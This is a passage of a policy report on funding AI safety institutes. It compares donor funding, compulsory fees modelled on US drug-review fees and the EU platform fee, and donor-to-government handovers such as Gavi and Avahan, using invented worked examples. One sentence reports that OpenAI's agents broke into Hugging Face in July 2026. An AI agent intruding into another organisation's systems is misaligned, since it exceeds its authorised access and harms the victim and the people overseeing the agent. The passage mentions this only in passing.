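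Grants from an AI company and a foundation could shrink together if the foundation holds AI shares. In an invented example, an institute receives £5 million a year from an AI company and £5 million from a foundation with half its assets in AI shares. The shares lose 60 per cent of their value, which reduces the foundation's assets by 30 per cent. If the foundation cuts its grant in proportion and the company stops giving, the institute's outside income falls from £10 million to £3.5 million. A foundation with no AI shares would have continued to pay £5 million.

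One argument for tying donations to AI wealth is that donors would have more to give while AI companies were growing quickly, which is probably when governments would need the most testing. But if share prices fell, donors would have less to give, while models already in use would still pose risks and an institute would still have to pay its staff.

Donors who own shares in AI developers may also have a conflict of interest, since a bad test result could lower the value of those shares. There is some evidence that this doesn't stop them from funding scrutiny. Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of the two organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. However, OpenAI chose the investigators, so the example is better evidence of the donor's willingness to fund scrutiny than of the investigation's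 independence.

Personal connections also link philanthropies, AI developers and government. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, advises the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, once made a grant to OpenAI and expected "informal relationships" between their staff to help the two organisations work together (Open Philanthropy, *OpenAI general support*). Matt Clifford, who welcomed the biosecurity laboratory on behalf of Anthropic, is a former AI adviser to the prime minister (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google*).

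These connections are not evidence that anyone suppressed a finding, and some are hard to avoid in a small field. But a government that wants to spread its risks should consider more than the number of backers. It could ask each donor what share of its assets depends on AI companies, just as it asks advisers to declare their interests.

### Three measures of dependence

Governments can measure dependence on outside contributors by the share of cash that comes from all of them, the share that comes from the largest, and the work that would stop if one left. The table applies these measures to three British activities.

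| Activity | Outsiders' share of cash | Largest outside giver | Work that would stop if a giver left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | At least 21% | OpenAI is the largest confirmed, with 21% of the fund | About 12 of 60 projects in a similar round without OpenAI |
| Tests of unreleased models | None confirmed | No confirmed cash givers | Tests of that developer's unreleased models |
| Biosecurity initiative | None confirmed, but credits could equal 55% of the total at list price | OpenAI or Anthropic, with at least half of the credits | Work that relies on that company's models, unless the government paid for them |

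If researchers spend the Alignment Project's £27 million over two years, the longest recommended length for a project, the fund pays out £13.5 million a year, of which £2.8 million comes from OpenAI. If only OpenAI's money is added to the institute's £60 million budget for 2026/27, outside funding makes up 4 per cent of the total.

Counting the whole fund as outside money puts the outside share at 18 per cent of the money that the institute spends or helps to direct. This is too high, because the institute and other British public bodies paid for part of the fund. The true share is probably between 4 and 18 per cent. Outside money may cover none of the institute's own running costs, since the fund's grants go to other organisations.

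The share of funding that comes from outside also depends on the period measured. The institute is due to receive £360 million over the four years to March 2030, including the October increase. If the Alignment Project has no more rounds, outside money would make up between 1.5 and 7 per cent of the combined four-year total.

OpenAI's share of the outside money must be higher than its 21 per cent share of the whole fund. For example, if British public bodies contributed £10 million, OpenAI would have provided a third of the remaining £17 million. It may also make sense to count OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and AWS as a single funder when assessing risk, because a sharp fall in the AI market could lead all four to cut their support in the same year.

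Resolution is far more vulnerable to losing donors than Britain's institute is. It began with Coefficient Giving as its only funder, so losing that funder could force it to close. Britain's institute could still pay its own staff if every philanthropic backer of the Alignment Project withdrew.

Losing OpenAI's £5.6 million in cash would have a moderate effect. At an average of £450,000 per project, that money pays for about 12 projects, so a similar round without the company could support about 48. The government could replace the contribution with less than 5 per cent of the £120 million it announced in October 2026.

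Losing a developer's cooperation would be much more serious, though it would not change either cash measure. If Anthropic stopped sharing its unreleased models, the institute could study only the models the company made available in Britain, which in September 2026 did not include Mythos 5.1.

The companies also risk much less than the institute if the relationship ends, because a developer could start or stop donating with little effect on its own finances. CNA reports that Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year. The whole Alignment Project, worth about $36 million, equals about 0.3 per cent of that.

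The government can replace donated cash with tax revenue or a compulsory fee on developers. Neither would secure access to unreleased models, because a company could pay the fee and still refuse to share them.

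## Compulsory fees on the companies overseen

A government that wants AI developers to pay for their own oversight can charge them fees by law instead of relying on donations. Unlike a donor, a company that owes a statutory fee can't stop paying because it dislikes its test results. A public body sets the amount, so a company can't adjust its payment according to how lenient or strict the institute is. Companies may still influence the amount by helping to negotiate it or by challenging it in court.

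Developers may also be able to avoid the fee. Testing in Britain is voluntary, so if the institute charged £1 million for each model it tested, developers could save money by submitting fewer models. To prevent this, the fee would have to fall on every developer above a certain size, whether or not the developer cooperated with testers.

### Drug review fees in the United States

Congress introduced fees for reviewing new medicines in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA). Drug companies pay them to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine is safe and effective enough to sell. *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, gives the rates for fiscal year 2025. An application with clinical data cost $4.3 million, and the annual programme fee for approved medicines was just over $400,000.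 A company with one new application and ten annual fees would have owed about $8.3 million.

The annual fees give the FDA income even when companies submit few applications. An AI safety institute would need similar protection, because a handful of developers release the most advanced models and any of them might delay a release.

*Primer Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement*, from the Washington think tank American Action Forum, explains that the formulas for the FDA's fees account for inflation, the number of applications and investments such as new computer systems. The FDA can carry unspent fees into later years, so it can plan recruitment and long projects more easily than a body that must wait for each year's appropriation.

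About half of the FDA's budget comes from fees, according to RAPS. The share is higher for drug review, where company fees cover well over half of the cost.

Congress authorises the FDA's drug fees for only five years at a time, and the current authority expires in September 2027 (FDA's *PDUFA VIII*). Most of the agency's other fee programmes need renewal by the same date. If Congress missed the deadline, the FDA would immediately lose the power to collect much of its income. When appropriations are late, by contrast, Congress usually gives agencies a stopgap budget.

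The renewal takes more than two years. The FDA held its first public meeting in July 2025, began negotiating with drug companies later that year and finished the technical talks in May 2026. On 14 August it asked for comments on a proposed "commitment letter", which lists what the agency would do in return for the fees from 2028 to 2032, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The comment period closed on 16 October, and Congress must still pass a law.

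### The spending floor

A government may be tempted to cut its own spending by the amount it collects in fees. Congress guards against this with a spending floor called a "trigger". The FDA may collect the drug fees only if Congress keeps the agency's ordinary appropriation at or above a set level.

Suppose a government gives an AI safety institute £60 million a year, developers pay another £30 million in fees, and the law lets the institute collect those fees only if the government contributes at least £60 million. If ministers cut the government's share to £50 million, the institute also loses the fees, so a £10 million cut reduces its budget by £40 million, from £90 million to £50 million.

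That would deter ministers who value the institute's work, but it would also give hostile ministers an easy way to cripple it. A gentler rule would reduce the fees by £1 for every £1 cut from the government's share, leaving the institute with £70 million in the same example. The floor should also rise with prices.

A funding floor for one programme can lead to cuts in others. The FDA must meet minimum levels for both its total appropriation and how it allocates its money. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* reports that the House's proposed budget for fiscal year 2026 met the minimum total, but agency sources feared that the FDA would have to cut work outside the fee programmes to meet the allocation minimums. A floor for CAISI could likewise lead to cuts in NIST's other research.

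To enforce a minimum level of funding for the AI Security Institute, Britain would first have to give it a separate line in the budget that Parliament approves.

### Faster reviews and industry influence

Drug reviews became much faster after Congress introduced the fees. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The fees paid for more reviewers but also came with deadlines for the FDA's decisions, so a comparison over time can't separate the effect of the extra staff from that of the deadlines.

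The deadlines may have made some decisions worse. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Companies were more likely to withdraw the pre-deadline drugs for safety reasons. After FDA staff challenged the data, the researchers revised them but stood by their conclusion. Safety withdrawals are rare, so a few cases can greatly affect the result.

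Neither finding shows that reviewers favoured companies because the companies paid fees. An AI safety institute could charge fees without promising to finish its tests by a fixed date, though developers would probably ask for that promise in return.

The renewal talks are better evidence of companies' influence, at least over the programme's terms. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, calls itself "a lead industry negotiator" of the new agreement. Companies proposed changes to the wording on patients' experience of medicines (RAPS's *PDUFA VIII*). According to minutes published by the FDA, they also reviewed a draft of the finance section and asked for a more detailed breakdown of the agency's costs.

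Some of this scrutiny is useful, because companies that pay for a service have a reason to look for waste. For example, Eglovitch (2026) reports in *PDUFA VIII* that companies asked why fee-funded payroll spending had risen in fiscal year 2025 when the FDA had cut staff.

The industry appears to have won a larger concession over where companies test new drugs. The original plan was a $10 million penalty for conducting a drug's first human trial overseas. By April 2026, negotiators had replaced the penalty with a $2 million fee reduction for conducting that trial in the United States, though the agreement was not yet final, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The change affected what companies would pay and doesn't show that they influenced the approval of any particular drug.

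Patients and consumers had less power over the text. The FDA consulted them in separate meetings, and at the sixth, in April 2026, it gave consumer groups an overview of the proposed agreement. They raised concerns about public health, transparency and independent researchers' access to data (FDA, 2026). They could comment again when the FDA published the letter in August, but that was three months after the technical talks ended.

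AI developers might gain more influence from negotiating fees than drug companies have, because a few firms would provide all the money. A government could reduce this risk by consulting developers about the fee but leaving the decision to its finance ministry or legislature. The European Union already sets a fee without negotiating the total with the companies that pay it.

### The EU's fee on very large platforms

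Since 2023, the European Commission has charged the largest online platforms and search engines an annual fee under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal and harmful online content. The fee applies to services the Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The Commission estimates the next year's cost of supervising these services and charges their owners that amount in advance. In 2025 it charged €54.8 million for its work in 2026, and every company paid by the deadline, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). At the exchange rates used earlier, that is about £46 million, or roughly three-quarters of the British institute's planned £60 million a year.

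The Commission must spend the fees on supervising these services. In 2025 it spent €42.6 million of them, which paid for the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff as well as technical contracts, software and outside experts. The EU's ordinary budget paid another €3.6 million for related work, such as general policy guidance. Fees covered 92 per cent of the total.

Charging in advance lets the Commission hire before it receives the bills, but its estimates can be wrong. It expected to spend €58.2 million in 2025 and collected €15.7 million too much, partly because it recruited staff later than planned. It will account for the surplus when it estimates its 2027 costs. A new AI safety institute could easily overcharge for the same reason, and a similar adjustment would stop it from accumulating money it didn't need.

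The Commission divides the total according to each service's average number of monthly users. The law caps a company's fee at 0.05 per cent of its worldwide annual net income, according to PYMNTS's *EU Court Tells Commission to Redraft Digital Services Act Fee Rules* (2025). Net income is roughly a company's revenue minus its costs and taxes.

### The Meta and TikTok rulings

In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the first year's fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The judges objected to how the Commission had adopted its method for counting users, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the rulings, *Digital Services Act* (2025).

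The Commission doubted whether the companies' own user figures were comparable, and some companies treated theirs as confidential. It therefore estimated user numbers with data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and attached its method to each fee decision. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the EU General Court accepted that the Commission could use a common method but ruled that it should have set out the method in a delegated act, a detailed regulation that the European Parliament and national governments can block.

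The companies did not get immediate refunds. The court kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after its rulings became final, because refunds could have left the Commission unable to pay for supervision. It also found no error in the companies' basic obligation to pay. The Commission said the ruling required only "a formal correction", according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

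Both rulings are under appeal, so the 12 months have probably not begun. By the end of March 2026, 11 cases were in progress: two about the fees set in 2023, three about the 2024 fees and six about the 2025 fees. Amazon, Google, the retailer Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat had joined Meta and TikTok in suing. The newer cases also challenge calculating a fee from the profits of a whole corporate group (MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026)), an issue the General Court did not decide in 2025.

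The Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that by 10 November the Commission had not adopted a delegated act on counting users under the rules for designating platforms. The Commission could instead correct the problem by amending its separate fee regulation.

The EU's fee has so far produced reliable income despite these lawsuits. A government planning a fee on AI developers could avoid some of these problems by specifying in the law itself how the cost is divided, and by giving the institute a reserve in case a court orders refunds.

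### Loss-making companies

The EU's profit-based cap would be a serious problem for an AI fee. A company with €1 billion of net income owes at most €500,000, and a loss-making company owes nothing, however many people use its service. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal, which the cap would allow only if its net income were at least €22 billion.

AI developers can have billions of pounds in revenue and still make a loss because they spend so much on computing and staff. A government could raise £60 million under the same cap only if developers' combined net income were at least £120 billion. If most developers made losses, either the profitable ones would have to pay more or taxpayers would have to cover the gap.

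The cap would also treat similar developers differently depending on who owned them. A laboratory inside a profitable technology group could owe millions because of the group's income from advertising or software, while an independent competitor with more users paid nothing. If the government looked only at the laboratory's own accounts, the group could reduce the fee by charging the laboratory more for computing.

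A cap is meant to stop a fee from overwhelming a small company. A cap based on revenue could also do this, and a large developer that was losing money would still have to pay.

### Laws and bills on AI developers

New York has passed a law that charges AI developers for oversight. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)), so no developer will have paid the charge before then.

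The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the state's Department of Financial Services to divide the cost of administering the law among "large frontier developers" in "pro rata shares". These are companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue. They must file a disclosure statement and pay their share before they may develop, deploy or operate such a model in New York.

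The clause that creates the charge sets no rate and does not specify whether each company's share depends on revenue, usage or something else. The department may have to settle this in regulations, and the EU cases suggest that it should do so before sending the first bills.

New York's charge will pay for a new office that collects incident reports and companies' summaries of their own risk assessments. The office will not necessarily test models, so its costs may be much lower than an AI safety institute's. None of the money is meant for CAISI, which is a federal body.

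Congress could override the law before the charge raises much money. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would replace New York's frontier safety rules with federal ones (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, Jay Obernolte, who supports the bill, hoped it would get a committee hearing in November. Like his bill for CAISI, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before 3 January 2027.

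The FRONTIER Act would also require developers to undergo reviews by independent verification organisations. If developers hired these organisations themselves, they would pay for oversight without the money passing through a public budget, but the reviewers would then depend on the companies for business. A compulsory fee paid to a public body avoids this problem.

Federal proposals for CAISI itself rely on ordinary public spending. Obernolte and Trahan's broader draft bill, for example, would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

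### Dividing £60 million among five developers

A government could divide the cost of Britain's institute among developers equally, by revenue, or by usage. The table applies each method to five invented developers. The last column shows the most each could owe under the EU's cap.

| Developer | AI revenue | Share of usage | Group net income | Equal fee | Revenue-based fee | Usage-based fee | Maximum under a 0.05% profit cap |
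|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £20 billion | 20% | £10 billion | £12 million | £24 million | £12 million | £5 million |
| B | £15 billion | 10% | Loss | £12 million | £18 million | £6 million | £0 |
| C | £10 billion | 40% | £40 billion | £12 million | £12 million | £24 million | £20 million |
| D | £4 billion | 25% | Loss | £12 million | £4.8 million | £15 million | £0 |
| E | £1 billion | 5% | Loss | £12 million | £1.2 million | £3 million | £0 |
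| Total | £50 billion | 100% | | £60 million | £60 million | £60 million | £25 million |

Equal fees are the simplest to calculate, and a small company's model can cost as much to test as a large company's. But a £12 million fee is 1.2 per cent of E's revenue and only 0.06 per cent of A's. New York's $500 million revenue threshold would not exempt E, so a government that chose equal fees would need a higher threshold or a discount for smaller developers.

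A revenue-based fee costs each developer 0.12 per cent of its AI revenue. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as AI revenue, because a company that adds AI to a search engine or office software may not sell the AI separately. A fee on the whole group's revenue would be easier to check but would also charge companies for unrelated business.

Usage is a better guide to how many people a model could affect, but it is harder to measure. Stripchat's dispute with the European Commission shows how far estimates can differ even for a website. The company reported about 31 million monthly users, the Commission calculated about 62 million, and the company later revised its figure to about 37 million. AI usage would be even harder to count, since people also reach models through other companies' products and can run some on their own computers. Usage is also a poor measure of danger, because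 a model with few users might be the one most capable of helping someone build a weapon.

Under the profit cap, a government could collect at most £25 million from these companies, all of it from A and C. Equal or revenue-based fees would raise only £17 million unless C also paid part of what the others could not pay. Taxpayers would have to provide at least £35 million.

A cap of 0.2 per cent of AI revenue would work much better because the government would recover the full cost. If fees were equal except where the cap applied, E would reach its cap at £2 million and D at £8 million. A, B and C would split the remaining £50 million at about £16.7 million each, which is within the cap for all three.

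A fee on so few companies would still be sensitive to any one of them leaving. If B stopped offering its models in Britain, for example, the equal fee for the other four would rise from £12 million to £15 million. The government could hold their fees steady by paying B's share itself for a year, as long as it had set money aside for this.

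## Donor programmes handed over to national budgets: Gavi and Avahan

A compulsory fee works only in a country that can charge AI developers. A government whose programme began with a donor's money usually has to start paying for it from its own budget. No AI safety institute appears to have made this change yet, but governments have taken over donor-funded health programmes since the late 2000s. Gavi, an international alliance that helps lower-income countries buy vaccines, uses a formula to raise each government's share of the cost. Avahan, an HIV prevention programme that the Gates Foundation set up in India, moved whole local programmes to government funding and supervision.

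### How Gavi sets a government's share

Gavi began in 2000 and has required governments to pay part of the cost of its vaccines since 2008. The amount a government owes depends mainly on the country's gross national income per person. Gavi's *Politique d'éligibilité et de transition* (2025) sets the criteria for entering each phase of support, and its *Co-financing Policy* (2026) sets the payments. In 2026, 56 countries are eligible for support, according to Gavi.

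| Phase | Countries in 2026 | Income per person | Government's share of routine vaccine costs | What ends the phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial self-financing | 26 | At or below the World Bank's low-income threshold | Usually $0.20 a dose, with no annual increase | Income rises above the low-income threshold |
| Preparatory transition | 23 | Above the low-income threshold | A percentage of the price, rising by 15 per cent a year to a maximum of 80 per cent | Income passes Gavi's limit ($2,300 in 2026) and the government pays at least 35 per cent of vaccine costs |
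| Accelerated transition | 7 | Above Gavi's limit on entry | A percentage of the price, rising in equal steps to 100 per cent | Eight years pass, or 12 for small island states |

To enter the final phase, a country must have an income above the limit both in the latest year and on average over three years. If its income rose by more than 30 per cent in any of the past five years, it stays in the preparatory phase for two more years. Each new phase starts with a "grace year", in which the government pays under the previous phase's rules.

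Governments in the initial phase pay $0.20 for most doses, whatever the vaccine costs. They instead pay 4 per cent of the price for vaccines against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, and 7 per cent for those against pneumococcal disease, a cause of pneumonia. Gavi's *Integration of Board decisions (Dec 2024) into ELTRACO policies* (2025) explains that these percentages equal $0.20 a dose for the most expensive product that countries had chosen. Unlike a flat charge, a percentage gives governments a reason to pick a cheaper product.

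In the preparatory phase, Gavi calculates a single percentage that a country pays across all its vaccines, and raises it each year by 15 per cent of its previous level. A government that started at 10 per cent would pay 11.5 per cent after one year and 13.2 per cent after two. Its share would pass 35 per cent after nine increases. Until then, the country would stay in the preparatory phase however fast its income grew.

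In a board paper, Gavi proposed extending the final phase from five years to eight and adding the 35 per cent minimum, because countries in that phase were having financial difficulties that could prevent a successful exit. The board probably adopted both changes in December 2022, when it approved the previous version of the policy, and both remain in force. The minimum matters as much as the extra time, because a government that entered a five-year phase paying 8 per cent would have had to add about 18 percentage points every year to reach the full price.

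### One vaccine's payments, year by year

Suppose a country buys one million doses of pneumococcal vaccine every year at a constant $2.86 each, the price that Gavi's 7 per cent rule implies. In the initial phase, its government would pay about $200,000 a year. The table starts in the last year of the preparatory phase, when the government pays 35 per cent. Payments are in millions of dollars. The last column shows what the government would pay if the final phase still lasted five years.

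| Year of final phase | Government's share | Government pays | Gavi pays | Government would pay with a five-year phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year before | 35% | 1.00 | 1.86 | 1.00 |
| 1 (grace year) | 40.3% | 1.15 | 1.71 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 47.7% | 1.36 | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 55.2% | 1.58 | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 62.7% | 1.79 | 1.07 | 2.18 |
| 5 | 70.1% | 2.01 | 0.85 | 2.52 |
| 6 | 77.6% | 2.22 | 0.64 | 2.86 |
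| 7 | 85.1% | 2.43 | 0.43 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 92.5% | 2.65 | 0.21 | 2.86 |
| After support ends | 100% | 2.86 | 0 | 2.86 |

Over the eight years, the government pays $15.2 million and Gavi $7.7 million. With a five-year phase, the government would have paid $17.8 million in the same period. The longer phase saves the government about $2.6 million. From the second year, its bill also grows by $214,000 a year instead of $342,000.

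Gavi converts each government's share into a number of doses. In year 4, this government would have to buy about 627,000 of the million doses. Because Gavi can check orders and deliveries, a finance ministry would find it hard to meet the obligation by relabelling existing health spending. The rules also forbid governments from using Gavi's other grants to pay their share.

### Defaults and waivers

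A government that has not paid by 31 December, or by the end of its own financial year if Gavi has agreed, is in default. Gavi will not approve new vaccines for it and may suspend grants for its health system. To get out of default, the government must agree a payment plan and pay the current year's bill and a first instalment of its arrears. If it stays in default for more than a year, Gavi stops supplying the vaccine concerned until the government clears the debt, unless the board makes an exception. Gavi continues to help with outbreaks throughout.

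This penalty is awkward to enforce, since children lose vaccines when their government fails to pay. Gavi therefore makes exceptions for governments that cannot pay. If a war or disaster stops a government from functioning properly, Gavi can waive the country's full share for up to three years, or let it pay only part. In a severe fiscal crisis, a country's share can keep rising at the slower rate of its previous phase.

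Governments paid $301 million for 2025, 18 per cent more than for 2024, according to Gavi's *Strategy, Programmes and Partnerships* (2026). Every eligible government met its obligation except six with waivers: Afghanistan, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria and Yemen. The waivers cost Gavi $11.7 million, or 3.7 per cent of what governments owed. South Sudan had promised to pay part of its bill by the end of April 2026, then asked for a full waiver.

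Payments have also grown over a longer period, from $84 million in 2006 to 2010 to $428 million in 2011 to 2015, $655 million in 2016 to 2020 and about $1.1 billion in 2021 to 2025, according to Immunization Economics' *Sustainable finance for immunization and Gavi transition* (2025). Gavi (2026) expects the total to double between 2026 and 2030.

However, about 20 per cent of the 2025 total, or $61 million, came from low-interest World Bank loans rather than taxes, and Nigeria accounted for 93 per cent of that borrowing. Nigerian taxpayers will eventually repay the loans, but until then the vaccines depend on a foreign lender. The World Bank is also due to pay Somalia's partial share through UNICEF, so a country can appear to meet its obligation without its government paying.

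### After Gavi's support ends

By 2022, 19 countries had moved to paying in full. Angola and Timor-Leste became eligible for support again in 2026, which leaves 17. The transition has been slower than Gavi planned. *Gavi's Transition Policy*, an article on how the rules developed, projected that funding would end for 19 countries between 2016 and 2020, but it ended for only 16.

"Fully self-financing" also overstates what some of them paid, because Gavi continued to support inactivated polio vaccine in many former recipient countries under an exceptional policy. The board has now ended this support for upper-middle-income countries and will phase it out for lower-middle-income ones by 2028. Gavi (2026) estimates that the change will cost four upper-middle-income countries about $1.5 million and nine lower-middle-income countries about $29 million.

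Former recipients keep some advantages. Several manufacturers have promised them prices close to Gavi's, under certain conditions and for a limited time. Lower-middle-income countries can also get help to introduce particular vaccines, including half the doses for the first age group they vaccinate, but after that they pay for everything.

Vaccination coverage can fall even when a country pays for its vaccines in full. In Bolivia, which has done so since 2018, coverage fell from 75 per cent in 2022 to 68 per cent in 2024. The decline came at least four years after Gavi's support ended, so the handover may not have caused it. A fair test of the effect of handovers would compare coverage before and after each one with coverage in similar countries that kept their support. Gavi rates Bolivia and Indonesia as medium risks for the withdrawal of polio vaccine support, Indonesia because of frequent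 outbreaks, and eight other former recipients as low risks.

Some countries left Gavi support without having introduced important vaccines. In 2022, Devex reported, citing a Gavi board document, that of the 19 countries that had left, six did not routinely give pneumococcal vaccine, eight lacked the vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, and nine lacked HPV vaccine. A government can therefore meet its whole obligation and still offer children less protection than countries that Gavi supports.

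### Nigeria's return to an earlier phase

Nigeria is the largest test of the formula, with about 7.7 million births a year. It was due to pay for all its vaccines from 2028. *Nigeria Immunization Financing* (2026), by Pharos Global Health Advisors, reports that by 2024 the government was paying between 50 and 86 per cent of the cost, depending on the vaccine. Pharos is a consultancy that advises Nigeria's health minister, partly with Gates Foundation money, and it helped to shape the programme it describes.

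Pharos calculated that vaccines would take up to 12.5 per cent of the federal health budget by 2030, compared with 5.3 per cent in 2024. Pharos and the ministry agreed that the government could sustain at most 5 per cent. Tax collection was low and Nigeria's economy had shrunk in dollar terms, so the government could afford fewer imported doses just as its share of the vaccine bill was rising.

Because Nigeria's income had fallen, Gavi's formula moved the country back for 2026 from the final phase to the preparatory one, where a government never pays more than 80 per cent of a vaccine's price. Pharos expects this to save Nigeria hundreds of millions of dollars, with Gavi paying part of the cost until at least 2030. But Nigeria's support no longer has a fixed end date. It will continue until the country's income passes Gavi's limit again, and then for up to eight more years.

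Better cost estimates also helped. In 2024 Pharos estimated that Nigeria's vaccines would cost about $583 million over three years, whereas the government had assumed roughly $1.1 billion in its budget framework. A government that overestimates costs this much may reject a handover plan it could afford.

Part of the later savings came from scaling back vaccination plans. The government lowered its coverage forecasts, slowed the introduction of the malaria vaccine and dropped plans for two other vaccines. This cut the projected cost for 2026 to 2030 from about $1.5 billion to $935 million. Even then, $271 million would be unfunded if the government kept to its spending limit.

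To close the gap, Pharos favours reserving about 0.6 per cent of the revenue that Nigeria's federal and state governments share. It projects that revenue at $33.7 billion in 2026, so the reserved portion would be about $200 million a year. The money would flow automatically, without annual budget negotiations. Pharos prefers this to relying only on two existing health budgets that have proved unreliable, because approved funds are of little use to a vaccine programme if the finance ministry releases them late.

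Five other countries moved back to the preparatory phase in 2026. Angola, Kenya, Laos and the Solomon Islands did so because Gavi raised its income limit, and Timor-Leste did so because its income fell sharply. Gavi raised the limit to reduce the risk of failed handovers, so these moves partly reflect a judgement that the old rules had pushed countries out too early.

### Donor cuts in 2025 and 2026

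The formula protects a government from a sudden withdrawal only while Gavi has money. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the United States would stop contributing. According to Business Recorder, the Trump administration had already planned to cut about $300 million a year, roughly what all recipient governments together paid for 2025. By then Gavi had raised more than $9 billion of the $11.9 billion it sought for 2026 to 2030. allAfrica's *Gavi to Boost Funding for Fragile States Despite Tight Budget* later put the available money at about $10 billion.

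Gavi passed part of the shortfall on to governments. In December 2024 its board decided that countries in the two later phases should pay at most 35 per cent of the price when they first introduced most new vaccines. Devex's *A $3B funding shortfall leaves Gavi's board trying to fill the gaps* reports that the board withdrew some of its relief for new vaccines in July 2025. The current policy has no 35 per cent limit, and a country that applies for a new vaccine in the sixth year of the final phase now starts at 80 per cent. For a $2.86 dose, its government would pay $2.29 instead of $1.00.

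Other costs are also shifting to governments. From January 2027, new rules set governments' share of the doses for preventive campaigns at 2, 10 or 20 per cent, depending on the phase. Governments pay half as much if they combine campaigns, and nothing for campaigns that respond to an outbreak. Support for polio vaccines is also ending. Viet Nam and Bhutan have asked for short extensions, Ukraine for continued help because of its exceptional circumstances, and Cuba for a reversal of the decision.

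Gavi has also replaced open-ended support for each vaccine with a fixed five-year budget for each country, so governments bear more of the risk that prices or birth numbers will exceed the forecast. Pharos Global Health Advisors report that Gavi proposed $342 million for Nigeria, and they now expect the country's programme to cost $858 million. Nigeria's own share would be about $460 million. Together, the two shares fall about $56 million short of the expected cost, and this difference has yet to be reconciled.

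The poorest countries got some protection. In July 2026 the board approved up to $100 million in waivers for countries in crisis, according to allAfrica's *Gavi Doubles Down On Global Immunization Drive, Targets 500 Million More Children*. But a published payment schedule helps governments plan only if the donor can afford to keep to it, and the board changed the payment rules for other countries three times between December 2024 and July 2026. A finance ministry that had planned its budget around the 2024 version would have had to revise it twice.

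### Avahan's three rounds

Avahan started in 2003 and worked in six Indian states. Its local programmes served people at high risk of HIV, including sex workers, men who have sex with men, transgender people and people who inject drugs. The programmes offered condoms, testing and treatment for sexually transmitted infections, and education by members of the same communities. Local nonprofits ran the programmes, and a larger nonprofit in each state supervised them.

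The Gates Foundation planned from the beginning to hand Avahan over to the Indian government, according to *From me to HIV*, a study of how the people Avahan served experienced the handover. The foundation transferred about 10 per cent of the local programmes in 2009, 20 per cent in 2011 and 70 per cent in 2012. *Management practices to support donor transition* gives the total as about 200 programmes, which would mean rounds of roughly 20, 40 and 140. *From me to HIV* gives it as more than 130, so the size of each round is uncertain.

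India already had a national AIDS programme that could take over Avahan's local programmes. The National AIDS Control Organisation became responsible for national management, and each state's AIDS control society for supervising the local programmes. The government therefore did not have to create and fund a new public body.

Before each transfer, the foundation had to make its programmes resemble the ones the government already funded. A donor can pay higher salaries than a government allows, or fund posts that official budgets do not include. If these differences remain, staff face a pay cut on the day of the handover. Aligning pay earlier gives managers time to replace staff who leave, while the donor can still help.

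Foundation staff later recommended what they thought had helped: an in-country team to build relationships with local partners, money set aside for the transfer, support and monitoring afterwards, and enough time between rounds to learn from mistakes. The foundation did not always allow enough time. It had two years to learn from the small first round, but only about a year between the second round and the third, when it transferred most of the programmes.

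### What the evaluation found

*Transitioning a Large Scale HIV/AIDS Prevention Program to Local Stakeholders* reports a study of the handover conducted while it was happening. Researchers surveyed 80 local programmes shortly before transfer and 70 of them a year afterwards, and studied 15 in depth. Most earlier studies of such handovers in poorer countries were done afterwards, when staff may have left and memories faded.

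The first round of handovers went badly, but later ones were smoother. By 2011 and 2012, most staff had received training for the change, and the programmes largely followed the government's clinical, financial and management rules. Services continued to reach about as many people as before for at least six months after the handover.

Staff regarded many of the changes as positive, but after the handover government money arrived late, some supplies ran out and managers had less freedom to adapt their work. Community members felt that the programmes had narrowed their focus. A programme built to help sex workers with violence or police harassment as well as HIV may stop helping with violence and harassment if official budgets pay only for HIV work.

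Late payments are particularly hard on small organisations. A local nonprofit with a monthly wage bill of $8,000 would need $24,000 in reserve to cover wages during a three-month delay. Without that reserve, it would have to borrow, stop paying staff or suspend services, even though its annual budget had not changed.

The evaluation is stronger evidence that a prepared handover can work than that the preparation caused the success. The later programmes had more preparation, but their officials had also already been through one round of handovers. The researchers could not compare the transferred programmes with similar ones that stayed with the foundation, and six months is too short to detect a slow decline in quality.

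### Sharing a bill and transferring an organisation

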